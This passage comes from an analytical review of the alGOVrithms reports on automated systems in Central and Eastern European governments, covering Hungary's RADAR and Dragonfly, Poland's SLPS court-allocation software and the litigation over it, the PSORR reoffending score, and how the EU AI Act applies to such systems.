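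They also wrote that most of the systems they identified were for controlling citizens, but their table does not quite support this. Five of the 13 entries clearly fit: Hungarian fraud detection, Hungary's traffic cameras, Prague's parking checks, face recognition at Prague airport, and SZOPEN, a Polish system for collecting debts to the state. Three others manage or allocate court cases, and most of the rest serve schools, students or office administration. One, in the Polish town of Zduńska Wola, analyses a school's electricity use and may suggest starting lessons half an hour earlier to use more solar power. The claim is more convincing if one also counts the other Hungarian systems in the text.

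SZOPEN was still under development. Poland's finance ministry wanted it to search for debtors' assets and automate the seizure of their bank accounts, partly using data from STIR, the system for combating tax fraud. The ministry had not explained whether an official would check a case before the software blocked the money.

Hungary's tax authority has an older and larger system, RADAR, which dates from the mid-2000s. It combines tax returns, online invoices, ownership records and other data to suggest whom to audit. One module raises an alert when a taxpayer's behaviour changes suddenly. Another maps the links between the owners and managers of tax-evading companies and those of other firms. RADAR can also help show whether a company had enough staff or equipment to do the work it invoiced for. Officials still choose which of the flagged cases to pursue, which lets them correct the software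 but also allows their own biases to affect the choice.

The 2021 edition contained little about these tools because the tax authority gave only a short answer. Much of the new detail came from procurement notices, which show that RADAR runs on fraud-detection software from the American company SAS. The authority bought the software without an open competition, citing exclusive rights and the high cost of switching.

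### Cameras in Hungary and Prague

Hungary also depended on one supplier for Dragonfly, a surveillance project that was to store images from more than 35,000 cameras, including those in banks and stadiums, in a central government database. The state had not bought the source code, so only one company could develop the database further. The security services can in theory use the images without prior outside approval, and can run face recognition on them. Various sources told Škop and colleagues that the services were not carrying out preventive mass surveillance. When the data protection authority investigated new cameras in a Lake Balaton resort, it found that their face recognition function was switched off.

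Since 2018, a face recognition system at Prague airport has scanned everyone in the airport and sent the data to a police server, which looks for matches with wanted persons. Several legal acts govern access to the system, but the police and other agencies would say little about how it works. Škop and colleagues give no error rate. With millions of scans, even a very low rate would lead to many false matches. An innocent traveller could hardly prepare a defence without knowing how the system works.

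Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned police from using real-time face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding suspects in certain serious crimes. A system that compares every visitor with a general list of wanted persons would be hard to fit into those exceptions.

Prague's parking checks are less intrusive. Cars with cameras on their roofs cover every street in the paid zones at least once every two days. A private company, Iterait since 2022, reads the number plates and compares them with a database of payments and exemptions. It sends evidence of unpaid parking to the municipal police. The 2023 edition is inconsistent about the next step. It describes the fines as automatic but adds that an officer should review every decision first. A driver who has paid can prove it with a receipt.

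### How the recommendations changed

The 2021 edition has eight recommendations. The 2023 edition has three that apply to all countries and a list for each country, which Škop and colleagues also published separately.

| Measure | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Coordinating body in government | Regulator that monitors and audits | Independent body, for Czechia |
| Legal framework | Yes | Yes | Czechia and Poland |
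| Impact assessment before use | Yes | Not among the eight | Yes, compulsory in Poland |
| Open source code | Yes | Not among the eight | Yes, as the default |
| Procurement | Transparency clauses | National standards | Plans published in advance, for Poland |
| Training for officials | Not a main recommendation | Yes | Yes |
| Public register | Not a main recommendation | No | Hungary and Kosovo |
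| Complaints and remedies | Review and remedy system | Not among the eight | Authorities explain how to complain |

All three editions call for civil society to take part. The 2021 list emphasizes institutions and discussion much more, recommending an expert group, public debates and exchanges of good practice between agencies. These are useful, but a government could easily agree to them without changing any system. The list has no separate recommendation on appeals, which is a serious omission because the 2021 edition describes so many systems that give people nobody to complain to. Its best addition is the procurement standard, which would require authorities to state a tool's purpose and data in the contract notice and would limit suppliers' claims to trade secrecy.

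The 2023 edition again recommends open code and assessments, and its advice is more specific. It recommends that Poland require authorities by law to publish both the algorithm and the code, with narrow exceptions for security and business secrets. It also recommends that Hungary set up a public database of systems that make automated decisions or profile people. Hungary could build on the state's existing catalogue of its software, which, with a few exceptions, only public bodies can see. The advice for Kosovo is weaker in one respect, because it includes promoting the existing systems to the public, which seems premature when outsiders cannot check their accuracy.

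Neither later list includes a specific recommendation that courts publish their manual assignments and the pool of judges in each draw. After ACCMIS, that would have been an obvious addition, and publishing this information would cost far less than a new regulator.

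## Reception, and the court cases over Poland's judge-allocation software

The dispute over Poland's Random Case Allocation System (SLPS) began with an information request in 2017, before alGOVrithms existed, and in some respects continues. In *ePaństwo Foundation v. Ministry of Justice of Poland*, a case study by Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for lawsuits over digital rights, Izdebski recalls that many judges had long wanted software to allocate cases. But the SLPS arrived in January 2018, when in his view the government was trying to undermine the independence of the judiciary, and he says the judges were as unhappy with it as the foundation was.

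### From refusal to judgment

ePaństwo argued that the algorithm was public information. It also relied on the right to a fair trial, because the software determines who hears a case. The justice ministry maintained that the algorithm was "technical information", and in September 2018 the Regional Administrative Court in Warsaw dismissed the foundation's claim. The foundation appealed with the help of a small grant, €2,889 according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Access to government algorithms in Poland*. In December 2020 the free-expression group Article 19 submitted a brief in its support.

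By then there was official evidence that the software had problems. In mid-2018 the ministry had admitted that the software gave some judges unequal numbers of cases, and had promised changes. In 2020 the Supreme Audit Office, Poland's state auditor, examined the computerisation of the courts and concluded that the ministry had not launched all the functions of the SLPS and so had not achieved the "random and even allocation of cases" the project aimed for. The auditors were criticising an unfinished system, not alleging that anyone had steered cases. Škop and colleagues add that the ministry had skipped testing and had not consulted judges.

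The Supreme Administrative Court ruled for the foundation on 19 April 2021, a month after the second alGOVrithms edition came out. The court accepted that the algorithm was technical in that a computer carried it out, but said this was "due solely to technological progress". Because the algorithm's steps lead to the appointment of a particular judge, it reasoned, a description of them is information about how a public authority works.

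This reasoning is useful well beyond the courts, because it means an authority cannot exempt a procedure from the freedom of information law just by automating it. It is less useful where an act of parliament makes the algorithm secret, as with STIR.

### How the draw works

The ministry complied by September 2021. It published 46 pages of text and diagrams, according to Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021). Jan Żankowski, an engineer who reviewed them for the foundation, thought a programmer could write software from the description, although it left out the structure of the database and did not explain some of the inputs.

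Court staff enter a case, and the software forms a pool of judges. A later court case lists the main data for each draw: an indicator E for the judge's allocation, an indicator M for days of absence, a calculated "cost" of the case, W, and the judge's load before the draw. The ministry can use these data to pursue an even workload as well as a random choice. For instance, a judge who also manages a division can take fewer cases than her colleagues.

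This example uses invented numbers and a much simpler calculation than the ministry's. Judges A and B take a full share of cases, while C has other duties and takes half. If each judge's chance of being assigned a case is proportional to her share, A's chance is 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.5), or 40%.

| Situation | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct data | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Someone excludes B from the draw | 67% | 0% | 33% |
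| Someone enters C's share as full | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The random number generator works perfectly in all three situations, but a judge's chances of being drawn depend heavily on what people enter. Żankowski was therefore troubled by a control labelled "Exclude from the draw". The description did not make clear who operated it or under what rules.

Balancing workloads can also make a draw easier to predict. If software strongly favours the judge with the lightest load, a clerk who can see the loads may be able to guess who is next, and could influence the result by choosing when to register a case.

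The ministry did introduce one good safeguard. The court attaches a printout to each case file listing the judges in the draw, their weights and the result, and the parties can try to challenge it. In the example above, a party could notice that B was missing and ask why.

### What the source code would add

On 26 May 2022 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled, for similar reasons, that the SLPS source code was also public information. Škop and colleagues report that the ministry had still not released it by March 2023. It does not appear to have done so since, as EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, a commentary updated in 2026, describes the code as still unpublished. Poland's rules on reusing public data allow but do not require authorities to release source code.

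The code would show, for instance, whether the random numbers are predictable. Some generators start from the computer's clock time, and someone who knows that time precisely enough can work out the numbers. There is no evidence that the SLPS has this fault, but the published description does not rule it out.

Żankowski doubted that even the code would be enough, because the ministry could run a modified version, or someone could repeat the draw until it picked the judge they wanted. If ten judges are equally likely to be drawn, someone who runs the draw seven times has a 52% chance of getting a particular judge at least once (1 − 0.9⁷).

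He proposed publishing the inputs and taking the randomness from a public source, such as lottery results or share prices. The ministry would have to fix the list of cases, judges and weights before the lottery. Anyone could then run the published algorithm with the winning numbers and check that it chose the same judge, without having to trust the ministry's computer. However, the public would learn some details about judges' workloads and absences.

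The foundation also sued for a report on all the draws so far, and that case was before the Supreme Administrative Court in September 2021. Its outcome is unclear. The records would help assess press reports that the SLPS had repeatedly picked the same judge for politically sensitive cases against one person. With ten equally likely judges, three cases against the same defendant would all go to one judge about one time in 100. This is sure to happen somewhere in a national court system, so the full records are needed to tell whether it happens more often than chance would explain.

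In 2023 Škop and colleagues wrote that there had been no reports of problems with draws for two years, and assumed that the ministry had fixed the earlier errors. That assumption seems too generous, because outsiders could not examine the draw properly and so had little chance of finding a problem to report.

### A defendant who asked about his own draw

In November 2025 a man who had been the defendant in a criminal appeal asked the regional court in Zamość for the data behind the choice of his judge. He wanted the indicators, the pool, and the identities of the employees who had operated the system. The court's president refused, and the man complained to the regional administrative court in Lublin.

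He lost in February 2026. In *II SAB/Lu 183/25* (2026), the Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Lublinie agreed that SLPS reports and indicators are public information in principle, and cited both of the Supreme Administrative Court's rulings. But it held that the freedom of information law serves the public interest, and that a party who asks about his own case is pursuing a private interest. He could read the report of the draw in the case file instead.

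This result is odd because a journalist with no stake in the case might get data that the defendant could not. Access to the file is a reasonable substitute only if the file contains what the defendant asked for. Škop and colleagues describe the printout as listing judges and weights, but do not say whether it names the staff who entered the data. Someone investigating manipulation would particularly want those names.

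### The minister's criticism and the EU judgment

In October 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, criticised the SLPS and said judges had called it the "ziobrolotek", according to 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025). The nickname combines the Totolotek lottery with the name of Zbigniew Ziobro, an earlier justice minister. Żurek's explanation, which he attributed to IT specialists, was that one person in the ministry could determine who got which case. His ministry held the code and records that could help to settle the allegation.

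Żurek announced that, on three-judge panels, the software would draw only the rapporteur, the judge who prepares the case. The head of the division would choose the other two under a set procedure. This may make panels easier to organise, but it would let a court official choose the majority of each panel, so the rules for that choice would matter at least as much as the draw.

The EU has encouraged random allocation of cases. Hungary's government, for instance, promised to introduce it at the Curia, the country's supreme court, under the mechanism that makes EU money conditional on the rule of law. C-159/25, a case from Warsaw, raised the question of what safeguards allocation software needs.

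The college of Warsaw's regional court, one of its administrative bodies, had released a judge from cases already assigned to her, and the SLPS had drawn a replacement. The referring court considered the release arbitrary and contrary to national law, and asked the EU Court of Justice whether a court composed in this way was still an independent tribunal established by law. The official notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also raises the minister's role. The minister had developed the software and written the rules for the draw (paragraphs 43 to 76 of a 2019 regulation), and outsiders could not verify how the software worked.

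In March 2026 Advocate General Dean Spielmann, who advises the court, saw the main problem in the human decision made before the draw. According to EU Law Radar's summary of his opinion, national law may not let a court body take cases away from a judge without criteria and reasons, even if the judge agrees. He considered random allocation acceptable with safeguards against arbitrary use and interference. He did not think the judge needed a separate right to sue if a court could review the allocation within the case itself.

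On 15 October 2026, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a court formed through such a draw counts as an independent and impartial tribunal when the original judge had asked to be released, even if she cannot challenge the reallocation, according to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026). The Court of Justice also indicated that the SLPS should operate on transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people.

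The judgment therefore disappoints anyone who hoped that secret source code would be enough to disqualify a court. But "transparent rules" is open to interpretation. The ministry can say that its 46 pages meet the requirement, while a litigant can reply that nobody can rule out interference without seeing the code and the records. Spielmann's emphasis on what happens before the draw also fits North Macedonia's experience, where the alleged manipulation bypassed the random draw or changed the pool of judges.

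### PSORR, a secret score for prisoners

Škop and colleagues found no systems for predicting reoffending in the countries they studied in 2023, and warned that such systems would pose a huge risk to human rights. Poland has since introduced one called PSORR (roughly, "in-depth system for assessing the risk of reoffending"). By October 2026, prisons had been using it for over a year. It is meant to make assessments more consistent, because they used to depend on how experienced each prisoner's caseworker was and how much time they had.

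Rzeczpospolita's *Najniższe ryzyko recydywy to 20 proc. Tak działa algorytm oceniający więźniów* (2026) describes the procedure, which covers everyone sentenced to at least three months in prison. A caseworker, a psychologist and a security officer answer questions independently. The software combines fixed factors, such as earlier convictions and a dysfunctional family in childhood, with changeable ones, such as finances, addiction and behaviour, to produce a score between 20% and 100%. Staff repeat the assessment at set points, including when a prisoner becomes eligible for conditional release, and the report is supposed to help judges decide whether to grant it.

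Monika Gorząch, a defence lawyer, objects to the 20% minimum because prisoners cannot get below it however hard they try, and she is certain that some of her clients will not reoffend. Paweł Kobes, who studies prison law at the University of Warsaw, replies that nobody's risk is ever zero, partly because prison can itself corrupt people. He is probably right, but that does not explain why the minimum should be as high as 20%.

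It is unclear whether the number is a probability or only an index. If it is a probability, about one in five of the lowest-scoring prisoners should reoffend, and the ministry could eventually check whether they do. But an index could also have a minimum of 20%, for example if staff rated every factor from 1 to 5 and the software divided the average by 5. A judge who mistook such an index for a probability could keep someone in prison because of that mistake.

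In December 2025 the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish organisation, asked Żurek for the source code, the full list of factors and their weights. It also requested the rates of false positives and false negatives, and the names and written opinions of the experts the authorities had consulted. The ministry did not provide the information. In late July 2026 the foundation complained to the regional administrative court about the ministry's inaction, and by 12 October the court had not set a hearing date.

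The SLPS judgments should help the foundation, since a risk score affects a prisoner's liberty more directly than the choice of judge does. The ministry could reasonably argue that prisoners who knew the weights of some factors would tailor their behaviour to the score. But nobody can change a past conviction, and publishing error rates would not help anyone manipulate the result.

### How much influence the reports had

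The alGOVrithms team's main claim of influence concerns Poland's AI policy. In the 2021 edition they wrote that some of their 2019 recommendations had found their way into it. The 2023 edition lists several of the policy's goals for 2023 that do match:

- a method for assessing the social impact of AI systems;
- a compulsory self-assessment before an authority uses a system;
- a model for explaining AI-assisted decisions and allowing appeals;
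- training for officials, including on the risk of discrimination.

The overlap does not show where the government got the ideas. An EU expert group had also called for transparency, assessment and redress in ethics guidelines it published in April 2019, a month before the first alGOVrithms edition.

The government did little to carry out these goals. Škop and colleagues concluded in 2023, based on interviews with the people responsible and the available data, that work had either not started or would be late. The digital minister was waiting for the final text of the EU AI Act before planning any legislation. Many local authorities were further behind. In a survey by the Institute of Urban and Regional Development, 60% of Polish cities had no strategic document that dealt with digitisation.

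There is little evidence of how many authorities used ePaństwo's impact-assessment template or its procurement guidelines.

There is little outside evidence of the reports' influence, and there are few independent reviews of their methods and findings. AlgorithmWatch mentioned the project in its 2019 survey, before the first edition was published. Digital Freedom Fund notes the foundation's comparative research on governments that denied access to algorithms, but the fund was paying for the foundation's lawsuit, so it was not a neutral reviewer.

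The 2025 articles by Jancat, by Sharp and colleagues and by Amiranashvili support part of the team's assessment of Slovakia, Czechia and Georgia. They suggest that the reports identified lasting problems, but they do not indicate that governments or scholars learned of those problems from the reports.

The court victories are easier to document. The judges in Lublin relied on both SLPS rulings in 2026, even as they turned down the defendant. But the foundation won those victories through litigation, and might well have done so without publishing alGOVrithms.

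### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns several of the team's recommendations into legal duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that help decide who gets public benefits or assess the risk that someone will reoffend. A public body must assess how such a system will affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The body must also register its use of the system, have competent staff oversee it, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

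The Act is weaker than the alGOVrithms recommendations on openness. It does not require public bodies to publish source code, although supervisory authorities can demand it under certain conditions. The register's section for law enforcement systems is closed to the public, so citizens might not be able to find a tool like PSORR there.

Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for the listed high-risk uses, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Under the Act, public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems already in use before the duties begin, unless a system's design changes significantly.

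The Act's biggest gap is in its definition of AI. It covers software that "infers" from its inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Wrocław's points system for nurseries almost certainly falls outside this definition, and the SLPS probably does too. The Warsaw court cited the Act in its questions to the EU Court of Justice, but EU Law Radar notes that a random number generator is not obviously an AI system.

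The exclusion makes sense if the main danger is software that even its developers cannot fully explain, but in most of the cases the alGOVrithms team found, people had written the rules and an authority was keeping them secret. The SLPS rules were simple enough to describe in 46 pages, but getting them took four years. Škop and colleagues called the lack of any regulation for such systems "a major gap" in the protection of citizens' rights, and in 2023 they found no plans in Poland to fill it.

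The Act's high-risk duties may or may not apply to PSORR. Predicting reoffending is on the high-risk list, but the duties apply only if the software counts as AI. If experts set all the weights by hand, the ministry could argue that PSORR is not AI. Outsiders cannot judge that argument while the ministry keeps the method secret.
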